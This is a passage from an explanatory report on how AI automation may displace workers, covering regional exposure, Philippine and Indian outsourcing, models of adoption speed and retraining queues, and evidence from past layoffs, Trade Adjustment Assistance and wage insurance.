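These workers make up the highest shares of jobs in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities and state governments employ many clerical staff. Large cities have the most of these workers in total, but they often make up a smaller share of jobs there, such as 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle.

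The differences between places are small, though. In 90% of the 927 areas that Manning and Aguirre studied, these workers hold between 3.1% and 5.2% of jobs. If AI eliminated a fifth of those jobs, an area at the bottom of the range would lose 0.6% of its employment and one at the top would lose 1.0%. If a fifth of factory jobs had disappeared, about 8.6% of working-age residents in North Hickory would have lost their jobs, compared with 3.4% in Raleigh-Cary. Clerical work alone is too evenly spread to leave many areas as exposed as North Hickory was.

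### What the index leaves out

*Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025), a review of a 2025 draft of the index, suggests also testing a version that counts housing wealth, because a home is many families' main form of saving. Counting it would probably raise the scores of older workers who have paid off a mortgage. But a clerk who loses her job in a declining town may find that her house has lost value too, so bank savings are a safer reserve.

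He also pointed out that workers can lose earnings even when their occupation grows. In a study of US earnings from 1980 to 2010, he and his colleagues found that technologies that increased demand for an occupation slightly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants earned more. A city could therefore gain jobs in an exposed occupation without helping the people who worked in it before.

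Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from local job losses that left related occupations intact, which is its most important limitation for understanding a whole industry's collapse. If AI affects related occupations together, the number of jobs left may matter more than workers' savings or skills. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, little of which AI can do. If enough did, child-care workers could face more competition for their jobs.

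### Where AI might eliminate the most jobs

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from the Tufts University research group Digital Planet, projects how many jobs AI could eliminate in each part of the United States. Its middle estimate is that 9.3 million of 151 million jobs, or about 6%, are at risk over the next two to five years.

The researchers first used data on what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate how far AI already automates each task. They then assumed that automation of every task would advance the same distance along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They converted those changes into job losses using the relationship between changes in tasks and changes in employment over recent decades. Finally, they reduced the losses for jobs that involve physical work.

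The estimate ranges from 2.7 million with slower adoption to 19.5 million with faster adoption. Digital Planet also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, so even an accurate estimate would be a poor guide to total employment.

The places with the largest shares of jobs at risk include San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle. New York could lose the most jobs, over 600,000, mainly because it is large. The least affected places include Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, where more people work in manufacturing or local services.

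San Jose and Seattle are therefore near the top of Digital Planet's ranking, but Manning and Aguirre find unusually few poorly placed workers there. Both results can hold because a place's total loss depends on how many people are displaced and how much each of them loses. Suppose AI displaces 10,000 workers in a technology city, who lose $15,000 each, and 5,000 in a state capital, who lose $25,000 each. The technology city loses $150 million and the capital $125 million, although each displaced worker in the capital loses more.

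State capitals and university towns appear on both lists. The smaller cities that Digital Planet rates as high-risk include the state capitals Madison, Olympia and Tallahassee and the university towns Boulder and Ann Arbor. Such places may have both many researchers and analysts whose work AI can do and many clerks who would struggle to find other jobs.

Raleigh is also among the cities where Digital Planet expects a high share of job losses. Places with many graduates, such as Raleigh, did better after the China trade shock. But AI can do much of the work graduates do, so a highly educated workforce may not offer the same protection this time.

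Job losses might be concentrated in places like Washington. Digital Planet estimates that 11.3% of jobs in the District of Columbia are at risk, nearly twice the national rate. Losing that many jobs within a few years would be serious even in a rich city. Restaurants and shops that depend on office workers would also be hurt, and Digital Planet's figures do not appear to include those effects.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, also predict different effects across five US technology regions, but the differences come from their assumptions about adoption. Within each region, they multiply every occupation's score by the same adoption rate. For 2030, their formula gives a rate of about 0.91 for the San Francisco Bay Area and 0.69 for New York, so every occupation scores about a third higher in the Bay Area than in New York, whatever local employers do.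 These scores illustrate what early adoption could mean, but they aren't evidence that the Bay Area will lose more jobs.

Digital Planet's figures are also projections, and the adaptive-capacity index is a snapshot of how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. Neither counts jobs already lost to AI. California's unemployment claims come closer to measuring actual losses by place. Claims stayed high in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is consistent with Digital Planet's ranking, but AI may not be the cause.

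### Philippine outsourcing is still growing

The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025, or about $21,000 per worker. According to The Straits Times, contact centres and related office services employed 1.68 million of the industry's 1.9 million workers and added about 60,000 jobs during the year.

Its prospects have worsened, however. In 2022 the industry's trade association, IBPAP, set a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it replaced this with a range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million, as Ammachchi (2026) reported in *The Philippine Paradox*. The top of the new range is 360,000 jobs below the original target, and the bottom is 50,000 below the industry's 2025 employment.

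The old target was probably too ambitious even without AI. Employment would have had to grow by 9.6% a year from 2025 to reach it. The new best case requires about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% growth that the economist J.C. Punongbayan gives for 2025. Ammachchi puts that year's growth at 4.4%. The lower figure may cover only contact centres and related services, because adding 60,000 workers to 1.62 million gives 3.7%.

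If AI helps each worker do more, revenue should grow faster than employment. In Ammachchi's figures, revenue growth exceeded employment growth by 1.0 percentage point in 2023 and 0.6 points in 2025, and the forecast gap for 2026 is 1.7 points. These figures are too few and uneven to show a trend, and higher prices or a move into better-paid services would also widen the gap.

Punongbayan cites research in which AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every Philippine contact centre made the same gain and the amount of work stayed the same, companies would need 1.46 million people to do what 1.68 million do now. The industry would have to win 15% more work to keep all of them employed. Lower prices might attract some of it, and companies are also trying to sell more specialised services. Omega Healthcare, for example, planned to double its Philippine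 workforce to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

Employment totals may miss some of the harm already happening. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally ending their employment. The American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees said its client Verizon had ended a contract, but that would not prove AI took over the work.

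Young Filipinos looking for a first job would probably feel a slowdown before experienced workers did. Hiring of young people has already weakened in American occupations exposed to AI, and a contact centre that needs fewer beginners can recruit less. The dependence is also spreading beyond Manila. Some foreign companies have opened offices in remote towns, where a closure could do more damage than in the capital.

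### Separating AI from US limits on offshoring

The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission aim to bring call-centre work back to the United States, according to Punongbayan. Clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect, which would slow hiring there even if AI made no difference.

The two causes should have different effects. If American restrictions were responsible, work for American clients would shrink while work for Australian or British clients continued as before, and American call centres would hire more people. If AI were responsible, work for clients in all three countries should shrink. Researchers could compare Philippine contracts by client country, before and after the proposals, much as they compared exposed and unexposed towns in the China trade studies. They would have to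 allow for American clients adopting AI sooner than others.

Offshoring also makes it harder to measure AI's effect on American jobs. US employment of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000 in the year to May 2025, while Philippine contact centres were growing. Some of those jobs may have moved to the Philippines, which would make AI's effect look larger in the United States and smaller in the Philippines.

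Low pay gives Filipino workers some protection from AI, and limits on offshoring could remove that protection. Suppose an American call-centre worker costs a bank $50,000 a year, a Filipino worker costs $21,000, and an AI system that does the same work costs $30,000. The bank keeps its Filipino staff. If a law bans offshoring, the bank buys the AI because it costs less than the American worker. The Filipino worker loses her job, and no American is hired. Even without the law, the bank would replace her once the AI cost less than $21,000.

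### How India's position differs

India's outsourcing industry, like that of the Philippines, faces pressure from both automation and US plans to curb call centres. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported in June that automation was starting to replace tasks that workers in the two countries used to do. That month, The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) described both countries as preparing to fight the US proposals.

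But growth in Philippine call centres is weak evidence about Indian jobs, because India's industry relies more on IT services, such as writing and maintaining software. Digital Planet expects AI to put 55% of American computer programmers' jobs at risk, one of the highest shares for any occupation. Indian programmers do similar work at lower pay, so AI may be able to do as many of their tasks, but an employer would save less by replacing them.

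India could also lose work without large layoffs. If an American company used AI to maintain its own software, it might let a contract with an Indian firm expire, and the Indian firm might hire fewer graduates. The firm's workforce could grow more slowly for years before it shrank. Clients also cut technology spending when their own business is weak, so a slowdown would not prove that AI was the cause.

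### When the savings go abroad

A Filipino call-centre worker gets little from the AI that replaces her because she served customers in another country, whereas people in North Hickory at least got cheaper furniture from the imports that closed their factories.

Suppose an American bank pays a Filipino-owned contractor $21 million a year for 1,000 workers. The workers earn $10,000 each and could earn $6,000 elsewhere. The contractor's premises, equipment and other inputs account for the remaining $11 million and would be worth $9 million in other uses. The bank then replaces the contractor with an AI service from an American supplier, which charges only the $8 million that the service costs to run.

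| Yearly gain or loss, $ million | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and its customers | +13 | 0 |
| Workers | 0 | −4 |
| Contractor's owners | 0 | −2 |
| Total | +13 | −6 |

The two countries together gain $7 million a year. If the bank and the contractor were in the same country, that country's government could collect $6 million of the bank's savings in tax, use it to compensate the workers and owners in full, and still leave the bank better off. But the Philippine government can't tax the American bank's savings, and the workers can't collect American unemployment benefits because they never had a job in the United States.

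If the workers spent a year without jobs, they would lose all $10 million of their wages, and the Philippine loss for that year would double to $12 million. The government there would collect less tax from them just as they needed more help. As with the tax preparers, a higher AI price would only shift part of the gain to the AI supplier, as long as the bank still switched.

How the losses are divided between countries also depends on who owns the contractor. TTEC is based in Texas, and India's HCLTech has recently opened a site in the Philippines. If companies like these lost their contracts, much of the shareholders' loss would fall in the United States or India. Workers in the Philippines would still lose their wages, and landlords and shops near the call centres would lose business.

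## How the speed of adoption changes the cost

Philippine contact centre workers would bear a higher cost if AI replaced the centres in four years rather than fifteen, even if the same number of jobs disappeared. Over fifteen years, many workers would retire or change jobs before their posts disappeared. Over four years, far more of them would be laid off and would be looking for work at the same time.

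Suppose an industry employs 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 leave on their own every year, and AI eventually eliminates 60,000 of the jobs. If this takes twelve years, employers could make all the cuts by not replacing people who leave. If it takes four years, only 20,000 people would leave on their own, and employers would have to dismiss another 40,000, or 10,000 a year.

Those 40,000 people then need other work. Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers that training, placement and hiring can move into new work in a given time. If the capacity is 8,000 a year, the number of people waiting grows by 2,000 each year and reaches 8,000 by the time the cuts end.

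### A model of the retraining queue

In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) estimated what such queues could cost a whole economy. He varied only how quickly AI takes over work and kept the eventual amount the same.

Adoption in his model follows an S-shaped curve:

yearly increase in adoption = κ × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of eventual adoption reached so far, and κ sets the speed. Adoption grows slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point and slowly again near the end. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35% of all work and that a tenth of this shift has already happened. On these assumptions, another 31.5% of the workforce will be displaced, however fast adoption is.

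Displaced workers join a queue for new work. The number who complete the move each year is:

M = Z(1 − exp(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of workers waiting, and Z is the adjustment capacity, the most people who can complete the move in a year. ρ is the rate at which each worker would complete it without a queue.

Suppose ρ is 1, so a worker would take a year on average to move if there were no queue, and Z is 2, measured in thousands of workers a year. When 1,000 people are waiting, about 790 complete the move each year, a rate of 0.79 per worker. When 4,000 are waiting, about 1,730 do, a rate of 0.43 per worker. If the queue stayed at 4,000, the average wait would be 28 months, compared with 15 months if it stayed at 1,000.

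Some people stop waiting and leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. In the model, they leave when doing so is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because it lengthens the wait and lowers the pay they can expect, as more retrained workers enter the same jobs at once.

### What faster adoption costs in the model

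Levy Yeyati compared two speeds:

| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workers displaced in the peak year, % of workforce | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |

In a workforce of 100 million, about 8.2 million people would give up work for good under faster adoption, compared with 2.5 million under slower adoption. Levy Yeyati set the model to match the share of displaced workers who had left the labour force in a US survey from January 2024, so the 8% is not a prediction. In the survey, the share who had left was about 4% among displaced workers aged 20 to 34 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67.

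Faster adoption also brings higher productivity sooner. The faster path reaches the halfway point in 2.2 years and the slower one in 7.3. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on how much AI raises productivity. Levy Yeyati calculated that output per worker would have to rise by at least 12.0% between now and full adoption for faster adoption to increase the total value of what the economy produces.

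Of those 12 percentage points, 8.1 cover the lost output of people who leave work for good, and 3.8 cover time spent waiting and retraining. But people who leave work gain free time, which they can use, for example, to look after grandchildren. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment with job applicants. Counting it lowers the break-even gain to 7.2%, which he calls the welfare threshold.

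He compared these thresholds with outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Two 2024 estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, come to about 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. The higher one is enough to justify faster adoption in terms of welfare but not output, and the lower one is not enough for either. AI has improved a great deal since these estimates were published.

Levy Yeyati assumes that wages make up 60% of the economy's output. By a rough calculation, if AI did the work of 31.5% of the workforce for 38% less than their wages, output would rise by about 7.2% (0.315 × 0.6 × 0.38). For output to rise by 12%, AI would have to cost about 63% less than the workers it replaced. Replacing a $50,000 call-centre worker with a $30,000 AI system would save 40%, just enough to pass the welfare threshold.

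### The cost to others in the queue

Each person who joins the queue makes everyone else wait longer. In the example with a capacity of 2,000 a year, suppose another 1,000 people join the 4,000 already waiting. About 370 of the newcomers complete the move each year, but total completions rise by only about 110, so the original 4,000 complete about 260 fewer moves a year.

Levy Yeyati estimated this cost for one extra worker displaced at the peak of the slower path. Her own transition costs society 1.22 years of average earnings, and the delays and departures she causes among other workers cost another 1.29 years. If she lost her job five years later, when the queue was shorter, the cost to others would be 0.46 years. Discounting later costs at the model's 4% rate explains only part of this difference, since it would reduce 1.29 to about 1.06.

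An employer deciding when to automate has little reason to consider these costs. Displacing the worker five years later would reduce the total cost, including her own loss, from 2.51 to 1.22 years of earnings. If average earnings are $60,000, the delay would save about $77,000. An employer that could make $50,000 by automating now would still go ahead, although waiting would be better for society.

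There is some evidence that displaced workers affect each other this way. Levy Yeyati cites Crépon and colleagues, who found that helping some job seekers in France reduced other people's chances of finding work. The job seekers were competing for vacancies rather than scarce training places, so the study supports the general idea but not his formula.

### Which results depend on assumed capacity

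Nobody has measured an economy's adjustment capacity. For his main results, Levy Yeyati set it equal to the largest number of workers displaced in any year under slower adoption, about 2.6% of the workforce. He then repeated the calculation with other values:

| Assumed capacity, % of workforce a year | Productivity gain needed, welfare | Productivity gain needed, output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
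| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again at the lowest capacities because many displaced workers would leave work for good even if adoption were slow. When capacity is 1.31%, for instance, 24% of them do so under slower adoption and 45% under faster adoption.

The rise from 8% to 26%, both break-even figures and the cost to others in the queue all depend on the assumed capacity. Doubling that capacity cuts the cost to others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. The welfare threshold is 3.8% if AI eventually does 25% of all work, and 9.9% if it does 45%.

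Other modeling choices matter less. A different queue formula gives a welfare threshold of 7.4%, and letting capacity grow by 5% a year gives 6.5%. The finding that a longer queue slows each worker down holds for any capacity limit.

Public training could provide only a small part of the capacity Levy Yeyati assumes. His figure of 2.6% would be 2.6 million people in a workforce of 100 million, while the main US federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. This doesn't show that his figure is too high, because most displaced workers find jobs without public training.

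A country can also have enough training places and job openings overall while some towns have too few. If AI closed a town's call centre overnight, its 1,200 workers would all need help from the same local college and employers, even if AI was spreading slowly across the country. A training place in another state would be little use to workers who couldn't move.

### Other reasons automation can be too fast

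Automation can also move too quickly when displaced workers can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, point out that a displaced worker often expects her income to recover, but no bank will lend to her against that future income. At a 5% interest rate, a firm values $100 today the same as $105 next year, while a worker who has spent her savings might give up $130 of next year's pay to have $100 now. When firms automate, they don't consider that they are cutting workers' pay when the workers need it most.

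Beraja and Zorzi applied this argument to a model based on the US economy since 1980. Without government action, half of the eventual automation would happen in 16 years. At the best speed in their model, it would take 22 years. People in the automated jobs would gain the equivalent of 0.80% more spending throughout their lives. Other workers would lose 0.19% and future generations 0.08%. The overall gain would be 0.20%, much smaller than the 4% in an earlier version of the paper (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022).

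*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also models excessive automation. In its model, the excess shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their lost income. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little. Displaced workers have usually recovered only part of the income they lost.

A government may also want to slow automation simply because automation hurts some people more than others. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study workers who are alike until a new technology or cheap imports hit some of their jobs. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers in routine jobs left them each year as those jobs were automated. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in those jobs after ten years. Incomes in these jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and in the model they recover by 2025.

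Lehr and Restrepo conclude that temporary taxes on automation would have been justified, but they find no gain from slower technological progress. To see why, suppose a worker does a task for $41 and AI does it for $40. A $2 tax on the AI keeps her in work, and society loses only the $1 saving. If the AI were instead less advanced and cost $42, society would lose the same $1 and also pay $2 more for every task AI still did.

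They also looked at Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5% over two years from 1990. In their model, a slower reform works better, with a quarter of the original tariffs still in place after ten years. The quick cut would have made sense only if about 20% of workers in the affected industries could move each year, but the estimated rate was 3%.

Workers may move slowly because the growing jobs need skills they don't have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men responded to new manufacturing methods after 1900 and to computing after 1980. Employment in the occupations that benefited from the manufacturing methods grew quickly, and both older and younger workers moved into them. Pay in computer-intensive occupations rose quickly, but employment in them grew only after 2000, and entirely because of younger workers. The tasks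 in those occupations were less like the ones older workers already did.

This kind of adjustment takes decades because it relies on one generation replacing another. If careers last 40 years and the ages of an occupation's workers are evenly spread, one in 40 retires each year. About 37% would retire in 14.6 years, but only 11% in 4.4 years. If the jobs that AI creates are as different from existing ones as computing jobs were, retirement would do little to ease a fast transition, and many of the remaining workers would find it hard to move into the new jobs.

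### The case against delay

Delaying automation also delays its benefits. Suppose that in the tax-preparation example, every preparer would spend the first year out of work. The government delays the AI service by a year, and every preparer uses that time to find a job to start when the old firms close. The delay saves the workers $60 million in wages and the owners $15 million, but customers miss out on $80 million of savings. Society is $5 million worse off than without the delay.

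The result would be different if the preparers would otherwise have spent 18 months out of work. The extra six months would cost the 1,000 preparers another $22.5 million in wages from new jobs, at $45,000 a year each. The delay would then save the workers and owners $97.5 million, more than the $80 million it costs customers. A long queue therefore strengthens the case for delay. But if the preparers carried on as usual until the last day, the delay would only postpone their losses.

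A delay may also be impossible to enforce. The Philippine government could forbid its call centres to use AI, but it couldn't stop an American bank from cancelling its contract and buying AI directly. Even within one country, a regulator would have to decide whether a piece of software replaces workers or helps them, and the same product can do both. A firm could avoid layoffs and still shrink by not replacing people who leave, so the loss would fall on people trying to enter the industry.

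### How quickly employers might adopt AI

The two speeds in Levy Yeyati's model are scenarios, not forecasts. The replacement of telephone operators was much slower than either. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, traced it through the records of AT&T, the company that ran most of the US telephone network. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, 30 years after an inventor built the first automatic switch. It had converted 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. At that pace, adoption along an S-shaped curve would take almost 40 years to go from 10% to 90%. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

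People at the time expected mechanisation to happen faster than it did. A speaker at congressional hearings in 1940 warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised within a few years.

One reason for the delay was that operators also timed calls for billing and helped people who didn't know a number. AT&T had to redesign its telephones, directories and numbering system, and teach customers to dial. Callers had been asking for an exchange by name, so the company put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name.

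Automatic switching also saved little in small towns. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, while one with 2,000 has about two million. A few operators could easily manage the smaller network. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least partly adopted automatic switching, compared with 7% of cities outside the largest 500.

Regulation gave AT&T a reason to automate because it let the company raise prices to pay for new equipment, though being a regulated monopoly might otherwise have made it slow to cut costs. Automation took even longer in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991.

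AI will probably spread faster in small markets than telephone dialling did, because a small office can use the same online service as a large bank without rewiring a building. The organisational obstacles are more likely to remain. An insurer that automates its claims desk still has to decide who checks the AI's decisions, who deals with angry customers and who is responsible for mistakes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but they think obstacles like these will limit the pace to how fast people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. Many heads of AI companies disagree, and some predict a century's progress within a few years. If AI itself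 becomes able to reorganise a company's work, AT&T's history will be a poor guide.

Research by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Levy Yeyati cites, found that generative AI spread through workplaces faster than personal computers had. But the speed that matters in his model is how fast AI displaces workers, and people can use AI without anyone losing a job. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had become common in exposed Danish workplaces within two years, with no change in average earnings or hours.

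Employment figures are a better input for the model, though causes other than AI also affect them. The number of US customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025. At that rate it would take about 14 years to halve, and ordinary turnover could absorb much of the decline. But if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, it starts slowly, so one year's fall could greatly understate later declines.

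Slow adoption also protects an organisation's jobs only while its customers stay. AT&T's subscribers had to wait until the company was ready to automate, but families could stop buying Britannica as soon as they preferred a computer, and the encyclopaedia's sales fell by more than half in four years. A call-centre contractor that takes ten years to reorganise around AI could lose its clients well before it finishes.

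## What reduced workers' losses and what made them worse

Displaced workers lose much less when other employers are hiring. American men displaced when unemployment was very high lost more than twice as much pay as those displaced when it was low. Government retraining programs raised workers' earnings for several years, and government payments to older workers who took lower-paid jobs got them back to work sooner. Disability benefits and tariffs mostly moved the loss to taxpayers or customers.

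### Losing a job in a recession

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used US Social Security records to study men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. The men were 50 or younger and had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They compared these men with similar men who kept their jobs, and calculated the present value of 20 years of losses using a 5% interest rate. For the later layoffs, they had to project the losses for some of those years.

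| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss, in years of earlier pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0% to 5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0% to 6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0% to 7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

A man earning $60,000 would lose about $64,000 if he were laid off when unemployment was at its lowest, and $169,000 if it was at its highest. Men laid off in recessions lost 39% of their pay in the first year, compared with 25% for those laid off in expansions. Both groups then recovered at about the same speed, so the men laid off in recessions were still further behind ten years later.

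More people also lose their jobs in recessions. The share of these long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5.0% in 1983.

A strong economy reduced losses most for younger men. Men in their twenties lost about 8% of their expected later earnings if they were laid off in an expansion and 22% if they were laid off in a recession. Men in their forties lost 15% in an expansion and 22% in a recession. Women also lost more in recessions, 3.3 years of pay compared with 1.3 in expansions.

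These estimates compare displaced workers with people who stayed in their jobs, which is a common weakness in such studies. When researchers included people who had left their jobs for other reasons in the comparison group, the estimated losses shrank by about a quarter. The unemployment rate explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses between years, so workers laid off in different years with the same unemployment rate could fare very differently.

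Employers often automate during downturns. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, many workers will lose their jobs during recessions, when job loss costs them most.

### The same layoff in seven European countries

Workers in some countries lose far more than workers in others after the same kind of layoff. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) applied one method to employment records from seven countries and found that Italians lost more than Danes. Comparing earlier studies could suggest the opposite because their methods differed so much.

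The study covered workers aged 50 or under who had held their jobs for at least three years and left a workplace as it cut at least 30% of its staff. It matched each one to a similar worker who had not lost a job this way. The table shows the differences five years later.

| Country | Loss of yearly earnings, % | Fall in the chance of having any work, percentage points | Loss of daily pay among those working, % (approximate) |
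|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Denmark | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| France | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Austria | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| Portugal | 24 | 17 | 5 |
| Italy | 28 | 18 | 7 |
| Spain | 33 | 16 | 17 |

These losses are not directly comparable with those of the Pennsylvania workers, because the European comparison group includes people who later left their jobs. Limiting the group to people who stayed, as in the Pennsylvania study, can double the estimated loss.

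Southern European workers lose more mainly because many of them never work again. Portuguese workers who found new jobs took only a small pay cut, but many found none. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, people who left work for good accounted for about 75% to 80% of the fall in employment. Women were more likely than men to leave for good, especially in those three countries.

Differences in workers' age, sex and previous jobs explain little of the gap between countries. According to VATT's *Study* (2022), a summary from the Finnish research institute that employed one of the researchers, losses were smaller where governments made more use of active labour market policies. These programmes, such as training, help people into work. The link also held within countries over time. Strict employment protection and high union coverage were not consistently linked to smaller losses.

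Training may not have caused the smaller losses, since a government that expands training may be making other reforms too. Employment protection may still help workers by preventing layoffs, an effect the study couldn't measure because it includes only people who had already lost their jobs.

Generous benefits alone have not made up for workers' losses. Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that Germany's long-lasting unemployment benefits replaced only a modest share of lost earnings. They also cite studies finding that displaced workers in Sweden and Norway were more likely to die in the years after losing their jobs, even though both countries have universal health care.

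### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 to 2022, the United States had a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and extended unemployment benefit for up to three years, as long as the worker kept training.

A group of workers, their union or their employer first had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether imports or a move overseas had caused the layoffs. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off during a set period could join the program.

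Workers at approved plants may differ from those at rejected ones, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) estimated the programme's effect on about 300,000 displaced workers using differences in how often investigators approved petitions. Two similar groups from the same industry could have different chances of getting help because different investigators handled their petitions.

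Workers who got help from the programme gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than workers who did not. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. Hyman thinks the skills went out of date, because the gains faded only in states where training was short. Most trainees took vocational courses, and the programme did not raise their level of formal education.

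An earlier evaluation found little benefit from training, but it may have understated the benefit. It followed workers for only four years, and its trainees finished their courses during the Great Recession, when few employers were hiring, while many in the comparison group had looked for work before the recession began.

Federal taxpayers paid for the programme. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extended benefits about $15,000, so two years of both came to around $50,000. Hyman estimated the return at 0% to 9.1% a year, counting training, benefits and the pay workers gave up as costs. He considers this a low estimate, partly because many eligible workers never signed up, which dilutes the measured gain.

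The return to society could be even higher, because the extended benefits are largely a transfer from taxpayers to workers. The resources used up are the teaching and the work that trainees would otherwise have done. But some trainees may have taken jobs that other applicants would have got, and the calculation leaves out those applicants' losses.

The programme could also encourage layoffs, because an employer that knew the government would support its staff had less reason to keep them. Hyman therefore left out people who lost their jobs after the decision.

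Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was always small. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 workers, or $27,000 each. At that cost per worker, helping all 3.3 million long-tenured American workers displaced from 2023 through 2025 would have cost roughly $30 billion a year.

### Wage insurance for workers over 50

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training, which older people are less likely to take up. It covered up to half the pay gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and only if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

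The payment makes a lower-paid job more attractive and encourages people to search harder. It also discourages waiting, because the two years began when they found work or when their ordinary unemployment benefit ran out, whichever came first. But people might settle for a bad job and still be badly paid when the money stops.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested this in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, who should otherwise be much alike. But disability benefit also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, they subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who could claim disability benefit but not wage insurance.

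Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years after being laid off than workers just too young to qualify. Over four years, the younger group earned about $69,000, and eligible workers earned over $18,000 more than that, not counting the insurance payments. Eligible workers did not take noticeably worse jobs. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so returning about three months sooner seems to have offset any greater willingness to accept low pay.

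However, after four years, the same share of eligible and ineligible workers had jobs. Wage insurance also did not lead more people to change industry or move to another county, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

Taxpayers appear to have gained more than they spent. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, and the government gained about $10,800 from lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. The saving on benefits would probably be smaller in an ordinary programme, because TAA's unemployment benefits lasted unusually long. But at the study's income tax rate of 19.3%, the tax on $18,000 of extra earnings is about $3,500, which would cover the cost by itself.

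Even with wage insurance, workers still bore most of a large loss. Suppose one of the hypothetical tax preparers is 52 and her annual pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000. She would receive $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second, when she would reach the $10,000 limit. Her ten-year loss, including a year out of work, would be about $159,000. Finding her new job three months earlier would be worth about $11,000 more.

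*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) workers in Virginia and found that retraining and wage insurance might have similar lasting effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance cost much less, since the average recipient got about $5,600.

The detailed rules of wage insurance seem to matter a great deal. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap between a worker's old and new pay, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had modest effects. In the American study, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. Germany made workers apply before they started the new job, and few did.

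A national programme might also work less well than a small one. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans filing new unemployment claims could get this wage insurance, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. If most applicants had it, an employer could cut a $40,000 offer to $38,000 because the government would cover half the difference. Some of the money would then go to employers. Eligible workers might also find jobs sooner partly by taking jobs that others would have got, which would reduce the saving to taxpayers.

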